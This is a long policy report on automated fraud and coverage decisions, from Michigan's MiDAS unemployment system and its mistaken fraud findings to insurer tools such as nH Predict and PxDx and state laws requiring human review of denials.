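The agency had reasons to replace its 30-year-old mainframe. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency spent $44.4 million on the project and also aimed to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its workforce, according to Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment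 System*. Soon after the launch, the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, which gave the agency far more flags to check with the smaller staff it planned.

### From a mismatch to seized wages

Five claimants later sued the companies that had helped build and manage MiDAS. In their case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued an opinion in December 2020 that describes how the system worked.

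The process began when the software found a mismatch between a claimant's record and an employer's. Some mismatches came from a crude calculation. When the agency had only a quarterly wage total, the software divided it by 13, as if the person had earned the same amount every week. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency claimed he had earned $723.62 in each week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was out of work. It did not require an employee to phone the employer to ask which weeks he had worked. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended averaging only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information.

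The software then sent a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper. The electronic version went to an online account that many people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. According to an earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, the form could ask whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but it did not explain why the agency was suspicious. The agency had also removed a warning, included on its previous form, that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. Claimants had agreed to check their accounts, and the lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but nobody tried to reach the people who did not answer.

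If a claimant did not respond, the software automatically made a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. It usually issued its findings at night. The findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, passed through their last stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. No one had listened to her explanation that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake.

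Claimants next received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted deliberately. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. People who phoned about the notices seldom got an answer. Undark reported that about 90% of the over 260,000 calls made to the agency during business hours in one month of 2014 went unanswered. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

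The bill included the benefits, interest and a penalty of up to 400%. The agency demanded that Cahoo repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who had represented people accused of fraud, called the 400% rate by far the highest in the country. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran, collected $8,946 in benefits and owed more than $50,000. In the fully automated cases, nobody considered whether the person's conduct deserved such a penalty.

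If a claimant neither paid nor appealed in time, MiDAS arranged for state and federal tax authorities to hand over their refunds. The agency could then take money from their wages. It collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk between May 2014 and July 2016. She had moved without updating her address, and several of the agency's letters came back undelivered, but nobody checked whether she knew about the findings.

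Staff who dealt with debtors could do little for them. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later recounted that the head of the collections unit had no power to stop collection. If callers asked about the fraud finding itself, her staff told them to hang up and dial another number.

The agency ignored advice that might have prevented much of this. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the rules that produced fraud findings. CSG had proposed that MiDAS only recommend a decision for an examiner to review, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG had also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Both the approval requirement and the change in culture would have discouraged examiners from overruling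 the software.

Revenue from penalties and interest may have made the agency slower to question MiDAS's results. The fund that receives this money grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and lawmakers took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. This gave the state an incentive to leave the system running, though it does not prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise revenue.

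### How many fraud findings were wrong

Two error rates for MiDAS are widely cited, 93% and 85%. Both concern cases that the software decided alone, but they have different denominators. The 93% rate comes from the unemployment agency's first review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 such cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% rate comes from the final count, published in August 2017 in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That count covers every case from the period in which the unemployment agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed.

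| Cases reviewed | Number | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first review | 22,427 | 93% | 20,965 |
| Computer only, final count | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| All unappealed cases, final count | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

The two rates are compatible. If the final count included the first 22,427 cases and their results stood, the agency reversed about 74% of the other 17,768. It is unclear why the first batch had a higher rate.

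Kohl and Carr both applied the 93% rate to all of the system's fraud findings. For 60,000 findings, that would mean about 56,000 false ones, roughly 12,000 more than the agency reversed. The appeals process resolved another 4,955 cases, which are not in the table.

A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the case fraud, not necessarily that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency stated that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than the 85% suggests. Its worst failure was to treat them as deliberate, which exposed claimants to a 400% penalty that honest mistakes did not carry.

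Some reversals reflected a lack of evidence. In May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons:

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
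| Staff reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% |
| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% |

Federal officials had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied wages for each week, and many did not. A few of those claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove. But the agency was checking its own work, and an outside reviewer might have reversed more cases.

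### What the staff involvement shows

The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the software made alone and 44% of those in which an investigator took part. Involving a person was therefore not enough to make the findings reliable.

The comparison can't show how many errors the investigators prevented, because both figures cover only cases that ended in a fraud finding and omit anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose investigators received 100 flags, of which 85 were wrong, as in the computer-only cases. If they upheld all 15 correct flags and 44% of their findings were wrong, they would have upheld about 12 wrong flags and cleared the other 73, correcting 86% of the software's errors.

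Investigators may also have corrected no errors. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, and it may have sent them the ones with stronger evidence. If only 44% of those flags were wrong to begin with, investigators who approved every one would have produced the same figure. The published rates are therefore consistent with investigators correcting most errors or none.

Employees could also play very little part in cases with "staff involvement". The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) described these cases as including contact with the claimant, but court records show that after employees opened both fraud cases against Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, the software took each from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds. Employees who made a finding themselves used the same rules as the software,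 including the rule that a claimant's failure to respond meant fraud.

### Lawsuits, refunds and new rules

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the findings were too frequent. A few weeks later, a US Labor Department official told the agency's director that fraud findings required a full investigation and could not come from an automated system. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November, the Labor Department formally found that the practice had violated those regulations.

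The parties settled a separate federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in early 2017. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to send fraud findings by mail as well as email, to collect wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and to delay collection while an appeal was pending. The agreement also covered the review of past cases. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million as a result. That averages only about $470 per reversed finding, because many people had not yet paid anything. In the staff-involved cases reviewed by May 2017, the agency owed a refund in 13% of reversals.

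Michigan lawmakers made human review compulsory through a bill that a Republican representative introduced in October 2015 (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*, 2016). The law took effect in April 2017. Under the *Michigan Employment Security Act*, the agency may not find intentional fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and decide independently. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) also stopped the agency from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce someone's weekly benefit. Lawmakers later cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

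Refunds did not compensate people for bankruptcies, lost homes or damaged credit. Grant Bauserman sued the agency over such harm in September 2015. He had protested a $19,910 demand on time, but the agency took his tax refund 195 days after its notices, before anyone had properly considered his evidence. It cleared him three and a half months later. Waiting until then to collect, as the agency later promised to do during appeals, would have cost the state nothing in his case.

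An appeals court dismissed Bauserman's suit in 2017 because it was filed too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, holding that the six-month deadline ran from the day the state first took someone's property, not from the day of the fraud notice. The ruling still excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before March 9, 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS began.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four justices of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages. This is a serious objection because the ruling applies well beyond unemployment benefits, but the legislature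 had not given these claimants a way to recover their wider losses.

The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people joined the settlement, and their lawyer said each would receive more than their full losses. Fox News put the lawyers' share at about $6.5 million, which would leave an average of roughly $4,200 a person. The settlement paid about one in 16 of the 49,910 people covered by the agency's review.

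Claimants had less success suing individual officials. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) summarizes a federal appeals court's ruling that the agency's supervisors were not liable, because the claimants had not shown that its procedures violated clearly established law. This rule protects officials who try something new, and few agencies had automated their fraud findings before.

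### How long people waited

The dates in the court opinions and Undark's reporting show how long it took the agency or a judge to clear the person after the agency's fraud finding.

| Claimant | Finding | Cleared | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Bauserman | December 3, 2014 | September 30, 2015 | 10 months |
| Teddy Broe | July 15, 2014 | November 4, 2015 | Nearly 16 months |
| Michelle Davison | January 15, 2015 | May 8, 2017 | Nearly 28 months |
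| Carmelita Colvin | 2014 | Early 2020 | Nearly 6 years |

These four people are not typical, since two led a class action and lawyers or reporters took an interest in the others' cases. Someone who never learned of the finding could have waited longer.

Compensation took even longer. A judge gave final approval to the settlement on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), and the state planned to pay by the end of March. At the time of the approval, Bauserman had waited more than nine years since the agency accused him and almost eight and a half since he sued.

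Colvin's employer had reported that she quit, but she thought the company had laid her off, because it suspended her and never called back. In 2017, while the case was unresolved, a county sheriff's office rejected her job application because of the fraud charge and her debt to the state. Her former employer finally testified in late 2019 and admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers, a fact that a phone call in 2014 might have established.

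Some people may never get a remedy. In March 2020 a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people whom MiDAS had accused. The agency's review had left about 18,700 findings in place, so much of the dispute may be about whether that review was right. Kohl reported that the agency would not reconsider a decision after the 30-day appeal period, even for people who had never received the notice.

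Michigan's unemployment agency also faced a new lawsuit for telling people during the pandemic to repay benefits before it had decided whether their protests or appeals were valid. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) announced a $55 million fund for them. More than 23,000 people stood to receive an average of just over $1,400, according to the agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic era class action* (2025). The promise in the 2017 settlement had covered appeals against fraud findings, so it left out people accused only of being overpaid.

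### California's suspended claims

California suspended 1.1 million pandemic unemployment claims after fraud scoring, and the state's Legislative Analyst estimated that at least 600,000 of them, or about 55%, were legitimate. The true share could be higher because some honest claimants may never have managed to prove their identity.

This rate is lower than Michigan's 85%, but the two measure different things. California was mostly checking claimants' identities, which an honest person can usually prove with documents. Michigan was accusing people of lying, and no document proves that a mistake was innocent. Michigan claimants could also face a penalty of four times their benefits for missing a questionnaire, which Californians did not.

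California's mistakes did more immediate harm, however, because the state cut off people who were relying on the money that week. At the state's average weekly benefit of about $330, each week of suspension withheld at least $198 million from honest claimants and kept at most $165 million from thieves. Temporary federal supplements would have raised both amounts. A short suspension might still have been worthwhile, because the state could pay honest claimants later but could recover little from thieves.

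### When speed is worth the errors

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. The Labor Department's inspector general put improper payments at no less than $191 billion, a figure that also includes honest mistakes. Michigan, which had been far too quick to accuse people of fraud in 2014, was too slow to stop it in 2020. Bridge Michigan's *Audit* reported that the state's unemployment agency sent out $8.5 billion in improper payments, partly because of sloppy hiring.

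The losses are a strong argument for automated checks before the first payment. Organized thieves can file thousands of claims in a day, and no agency has enough staff to read them that fast. Software can detect that 200 claims share one bank account and hold them until someone investigates.

The need to stop suspicious payments quickly is a poor argument for what MiDAS did. The system searched claims going back as far as six years, and many of the people it flagged were no longer receiving benefits, so taking another month to phone them would not have let any extra payments go out. For someone still on benefits, a four-week investigation could have cost the state at most $1,448, since Michigan's maximum benefit was $362 a week. The agency could have stopped suspicious payments quickly and still taken longer to decide whether someone had committed fraud and owed a penalty.

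### What states use now

States still rely heavily on automated flags. Their main shared tool in 2025 and 2026 is the Integrity Data Hub, which the National Association of State Workforce Agencies operates with federal funding. The hub compares a state's claims with claims in other states and with lists of suspicious email addresses, bank accounts and internet connections, then returns the matches. Under federal guidance, staff must investigate a match before the state denies benefits because of it. Kohl cites a 2023 Labor Department letter that bars states from letting such systems make determinations without human review.

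Some states are also using software in the appeals that are supposed to correct automated errors. Nevada signed a contract with Google in 2024 for a tool that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and recommends a decision to the official in charge. The tool could shorten the long queues that hurt people in Michigan, but it could also introduce automation bias at the one stage where claimants can count on a new review of their evidence. Nevada could test for this bias by having some officials write their decisions before they see the recommendation.

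Michigan strengthened its rules again on July 17, 2026. Before recovering an ordinary overpayment, the agency must now check whether the claimant qualifies for certain waivers, such as one for the agency's own clerical errors. It must also send a notice explaining the result and the right to appeal. People it finds committed intentional fraud still cannot get a waiver, and the usual limit on deductions, half of each wage or benefit payment, does not apply to them. The employee who decides whether a false statement was intentional therefore has great power over the claimant. The statute requires that employee to decide independently, but it does not set a minimum review time or require the agency to measure how often employees disagree with the software.

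### How private insurers screen claims

Private insurers use similar software on claims for damaged homes, cars and other losses. When a customer files a claim, the insurer typically:

1. Compares it with the policy, the customer's earlier claims and industry databases of claims made to other companies.
2. Scores it for signs of fraud, such as a loss soon after the policy began, an altered invoice or a repair shop that appears in many suspicious claims.
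3. Pays low-scoring claims quickly, sometimes without an employee looking at them.
4. Sends high-scoring claims to an adjuster or to its special investigation unit, a team that looks into suspected fraud.
5. Asks the customer for more evidence, such as receipts, a recorded interview or a statement under oath.
6. Pays, reduces or denies the claim.

Insurers have good reason to screen for fraud. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, a group that includes insurers, estimated in 2022 that fraud costs Americans $308.6 billion a year. The figure includes health insurance and government programs and comes from an interested party, but even a much smaller loss would justify some screening. Customers generally can't opt out, as with fraud checks on benefits.

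This process involves more people than MiDAS did, because a high score usually leads to an investigation instead of an automatic denial. But the investigation can itself cause harm, since someone with a hole in the roof may have to pay for repairs or live with the leak until the insurer finishes. California normally gives insurers 40 days after receiving proof of a claim to accept or deny it, and 80 days if they have specific grounds to suspect fraud. An honest customer suspected of fraud could wait twice as long and then receive full payment, and the insurer would record a paid claim and no error.

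### The lawsuit against State Farm

*Huskey v. State Farm* concerns this kind of delay. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer in December 2022 after a dispute over storm damage to her roof. She alleges that its fraud-screening software subjects Black customers to more scrutiny than white customers. Her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black homeowners were 39% more likely than white homeowners to say they had to submit extra paperwork. State Farm disputes the allegations.

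In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but allowed a claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed, finding only that its allegations were plausible. Under that law, a practice can be illegal if it harms one racial group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it to.

The survey is suggestive but can't establish that software caused the difference. It relies on customers' memories, and Black and white homeowners may have had different kinds of damage, houses of different ages or different adjusters. State Farm could resolve much of this uncertainty with its own data by comparing the scores and waiting times of similar claims that it eventually paid in full.

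A small difference in false positive rates could produce a gap like the one Huskey alleges. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups, and 2% of each group's claims are fraudulent. If the software wrongly flags 5% of honest claims from the first group and 8% from the second, it sends 490 honest customers in the first group for investigation and 784 in the second. Even if investigators clear every honest customer, 294 more people in the second group will have faced extra questions and delay. Better human review at the end would not remove this disparity, so the insurer would have to correct the scores or finish its investigations sooner.

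### Rules for private insurers

Customers who challenge a private insurer depend on their contracts and on state insurance law. Most states have long prohibited insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation. An insurer that denied claims on a fraud score alone would probably break that rule, but a customer who suspects this may have no way to see the score. In many states only the regulator can enforce the rule directly, although a customer can sue for breach of contract.

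The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. Regulators expect insurers to have a written program for overseeing AI, to test it for errors and unfair discrimination, and to take responsibility for software they buy. The bulletin, which covers claims and fraud detection, does not require a person to make the decision, but the extent of human involvement is one factor in how strict an insurer's controls should be. That is reasonable only if the insurer also checks whether its employees ever disagree with the software. Michigan's agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which its investigators had been involved.

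Most of the new state laws that require a person to decide denials cover medical claims, but a Florida bill introduced in 2025, SB 794, would have applied to insurance claims more generally. It would have allowed only a "qualified human professional" to deny a claim or reduce a payment. That person would have had to analyze the facts independently of any software and check the accuracy of its output. The insurer would also have had to record who made the decision and when. The bill did not pass that year, and its supporters reintroduced it for the 2026 session.

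The Florida approach resembles California's rule for ballot signatures, under which software may accept a signature but not reject one. It would let insurers keep paying simple claims within minutes and require human review only for claims they wanted to refuse. The required records would help a regulator spot an employee who had denied hundreds of claims in an hour. But the bill would have done little for someone in Huskey's position, because an insurer could still have used a score alone to decide whose claims to investigate and how long to make those claimants wait.

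## Automated decisions on health coverage

Many health insurers already work under rules like the one Florida considered. According to ProPublica, laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. The main disputes over software in health coverage are about whether that doctor makes the decision or only signs it.

### Where software enters a coverage decision

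Insurers use software before, during and after treatment. Before treatment, it helps with prior authorization. A doctor's office sends the insurer a request with billing codes and medical records, and the software compares them with the insurer's criteria. It can approve a request within seconds if the request meets the criteria. Other requests usually go to a nurse, who can approve them or pass them to a doctor.

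Software can predict how many days a patient will need in a long course of care, such as a nursing home stay after surgery. An insurer can use the prediction to plan the patient's return home or to set a target date for ending payment. If the prediction is too low, it can force the patient to leave before they can walk safely.

Software screens claims after treatment, for example by checking whether a test suits the diagnosis on the bill. A denial at this stage leaves the patient or their doctor with the cost of the care.

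A clinician makes the decision if they read the patient's record and could realistically reach a different answer from the software. But the insurer's records may also show a clinician's name when the software has already sorted the case into a pile of denials and the clinician merely signs, with no requirement to open the file.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His family says UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, stopped paying for his nursing home that summer although he still needed care. They say they then paid about $12,000 to $14,000 a month themselves until he died a year later. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, and Medicare Advantage is the version run by private insurers.

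Lokken's estate and other families sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. The tool predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with a database of about six million earlier patients. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company used it to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements. They also allege that managers pressed employees to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

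UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division said the company does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. According to the company, nH Predict helps caregivers plan what support a patient will need, while the coverage decision depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

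No court has decided which account is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case may therefore depend on how much of the decision its employees made.

The best evidence will probably come from the company's own files. The court refused to postpone discovery on the merits, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. The judge granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request at least in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to name their experts on whether the case could proceed as a class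 action. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still disputing a late defense against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance.

A Senate inquiry supports part of the families' account. Staff for the Democratic majority on an investigations subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth had denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The insurer was automating more of its reviews during those years, which is a reason for suspicion, but the figures do not separate the effect of nH Predict from that of the company's other changes or show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

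### Cigna and PxDx

The allegations against Cigna concern claims for care that patients had already received. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a system called PxDx. An algorithm flags claims for tests or procedures that Cigna does not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

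ProPublica reported, citing corporate documents, that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours for all 300,000 denials.

Cigna denied that it used the algorithm to reject claims without review, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it checks billing codes after treatment. This is a reasonable defense of the software, since checking a code takes no medical skill if a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses. But it does little to justify the doctor's signature, which implies that somebody considered whether the patient needed the test, something nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

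Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. As in the UnitedHealth case, the ruling addressed whether the allegations could support a lawsuit, not whether they were true.

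Cigna also set time targets for cases that doctors did read. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, told ProPublica that a dashboard recorded how quickly doctors worked, and that speed counted toward raises and bonuses. In early 2022 the targets were four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to PNHP, a doctors' group that republished ProPublica's investigation. Day recalled colleagues complaining that they could not do a good job in that time. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. If Day is right, Cigna's doctors had a financial reason to accept whichever answer was quickest to record.

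### What happens to 1,000 denials

The most complete figures on appeals cover Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research group, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. At these rates, 1,000 denials lead to:

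- 115 appeals, of which about 93 succeed and 22 fail.
- 885 denials that nobody appeals.

People with strong evidence have more reason to appeal, so the appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials. Some successful appeals also reverse only part of a denial, and others succeed because the doctor supplied a document missing from the first request. For these reasons, the 80.7% success rate among appeals doesn't show that 807 of the 1,000 denials were wrong.

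Selection can also work in the other direction, because patients who are very ill, confused or without a persistent doctor may have strong cases and never appeal. Former Cigna employees told Rucker and colleagues that the company knew many patients would pay a bill to avoid the trouble of appealing. The appeals data alone are therefore consistent with a very wide range of error rates among denials.

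| Share of unappealed denials that an appeal would overturn (assumed) | Extra reversals among the 885 | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 137 |
| 40% | 354 | 447 |
| 80.7% | 714 | 807 |

A random sample of all denials can narrow the range. For a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general randomly sampled requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week of June 2019. Reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or about 130 in 1,000, which is close to the lowest row. The sample is old and small, and the reviewers judged whether each request met the rules, while an appeal can succeed on new evidence. Still, the result makes 807 look much too high. Even 13% would be serious, because it would mean that more than 500,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were improper.

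The 2025 figures are less complete. Insurers had to publish them on their websites, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them for six large Medicare Advantage companies. On average, these companies denied 12% of standard requests and 10% of urgent ones, and overturned 67% of the standard denials that people appealed. Insurers do not have to state how many appeals they received, so the exercise above cannot be repeated with these figures. KFF weighted the figures by enrollment and included fewer companies, so the difference between 7.7% and 12% does not show that denials rose by half.

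Differences between insurers are also hard to interpret. In 2025 Elevance denied 5% of standard requests and UnitedHealth denied 17%. But in 2024 Elevance had required approval three times as often per member as UnitedHealth, and an insurer that requires approval for many routine services will approve most of them. In 2025 Centene overturned more than 90% of the denials people appealed, and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Centene may have made worse initial decisions or been more willing to correct them. Any denial that a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer an incentive to reconsider carefully. Denials upheld by other private plans don't go to an independent reviewer automatically.

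### What the rules require of the reviewer

Under rules that took effect for 2024 coverage, Medicare Advantage insurers must decide each case on the individual patient, considering the person's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Where traditional Medicare has established coverage criteria, insurers may not apply stricter ones. A physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review any denial based on medical need. In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long someone will need care, but must check the patient's current condition before ending payment and may not rely on the prediction alone.

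If UnitedHealth used nH Predict today the way the families allege it did, it would break this rule. Lokken lost his coverage before the 2024 rules took effect, which is one reason the lawsuit relies on contracts.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, was the model for several other states. Software may approve a request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical need. That person must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and insurers must let regulators inspect it.

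| Law | In force | Limit on software | Duty of the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Cannot deny, delay or change care over medical need | Decide after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's circumstances |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | Cannot make a denial "wholly or partly"; may do administrative work and detect fraud | Make the denial without the software deciding any part of it |
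| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | Cannot deny, delay or change care | Keep the clinician's role in the decision |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | Cannot be the sole basis for a denial over medical need | Have some further basis for denying |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | No general limit | Review each denial personally and use independent medical judgment |

Nebraska's law is the easiest to satisfy, because a doctor who glances at a file and agrees with the software has arguably supplied a second basis for the decision. Arizona's law is stricter because it bars medical directors from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas's law is the strictest as written, although an insurer could argue that software that only selects cases for a doctor to review has not made any part of the decision.

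These five laws describe what the reviewer must consider but set no minimum review time, and an insurer can formally comply by having the doctor tick a box. A regulator who wanted to enforce them would need records like those that exposed PxDx, showing how long each doctor spent on a case and whether they opened the file. Planted test cases would also help.

State insurance laws also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs, or to the plans that large employers fund themselves. KFF notes that these self-funded plans cover most workers who get insurance through a job, and that no public data exist on their prior authorization decisions. Some states have instead reduced the number of prior authorization decisions. Massachusetts changed its rules in 2026 to stop insurers from requiring approval for many services, including physical therapy, after collecting data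 on which requests they nearly always approved. This protects patients from both bad software and hurried doctors, but it also means paying for some treatment that a review would have stopped.

### How long patients wait

| Coverage | Standard request | Urgent request |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 7 days (14 before 2026) | 72 hours |
| Medicaid managed care | 7 days (14 before 2026) | 72 hours |
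| Federal marketplace plans | 15 days | 72 hours |
| California-regulated plans | 5 business days | 72 hours |
| Traditional Medicare's pilot program | 3 days | 2 days |

A request counts as urgent if the standard wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover fully. Most decisions come much sooner than the time limit. The median wait for standard Medicare Advantage requests in 2025 was about one day, and KFF attributed this speed partly to software.

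That median is a poor measure of how long the people who most need a human remedy wait. If software approves nine requests in ten within a day, the median will be under a day however long the tenth patient waits. Insurers do not have to report waiting times for denials separately. The deadline also does not cover the appeal. A Medicare Advantage insurer has 30 more days to reconsider a standard denial, so a patient could wait 37 days plus the time the doctor takes to write the appeal. For urgent requests, the decision and the appeal can each take up to 72 hours, or six days in total.

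Someone already in a nursing home can appeal faster. The insurer must give at least two days' notice before it stops paying, and the patient can appeal to an independent reviewer, usually until noon on the day before coverage ends. The reviewer normally decides within about a day of receiving the records. This works only if the patient or a relative can read the notice and act on it almost immediately. It offers little protection during the appeal, because a patient who stays and loses must pay for the days after coverage ended. If the appeal succeeds, coverage lasts only until the insurer sends another notice.

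### Medicare's WISeR program

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has rarely required prior authorization, or approval in advance. KFF counted about two requests for every 100 people in 2024, compared with about 170 in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year test of AI-assisted prior authorization, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators, and excludes emergencies.

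CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* and its call for applicants set out the process:

1. The doctor sends a request to the private contractor for the state, directly or through Medicare's regular claims processor.
2. The contractor's software may approve it without human involvement.
3. If the contractor wants to refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case.
4. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
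5. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, send Medicare the bill and appeal if Medicare denies it.

Doctors may skip prior authorization, but this is a poor opt-out. They must provide the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will cover it, and the same contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. A clinician examines every such claim, but CMS told applicants that these reviews can take weeks to months. The doctor makes this choice, so a patient who prefers it has to find a doctor willing to take the risk. CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests it approves at least 90% of the time.

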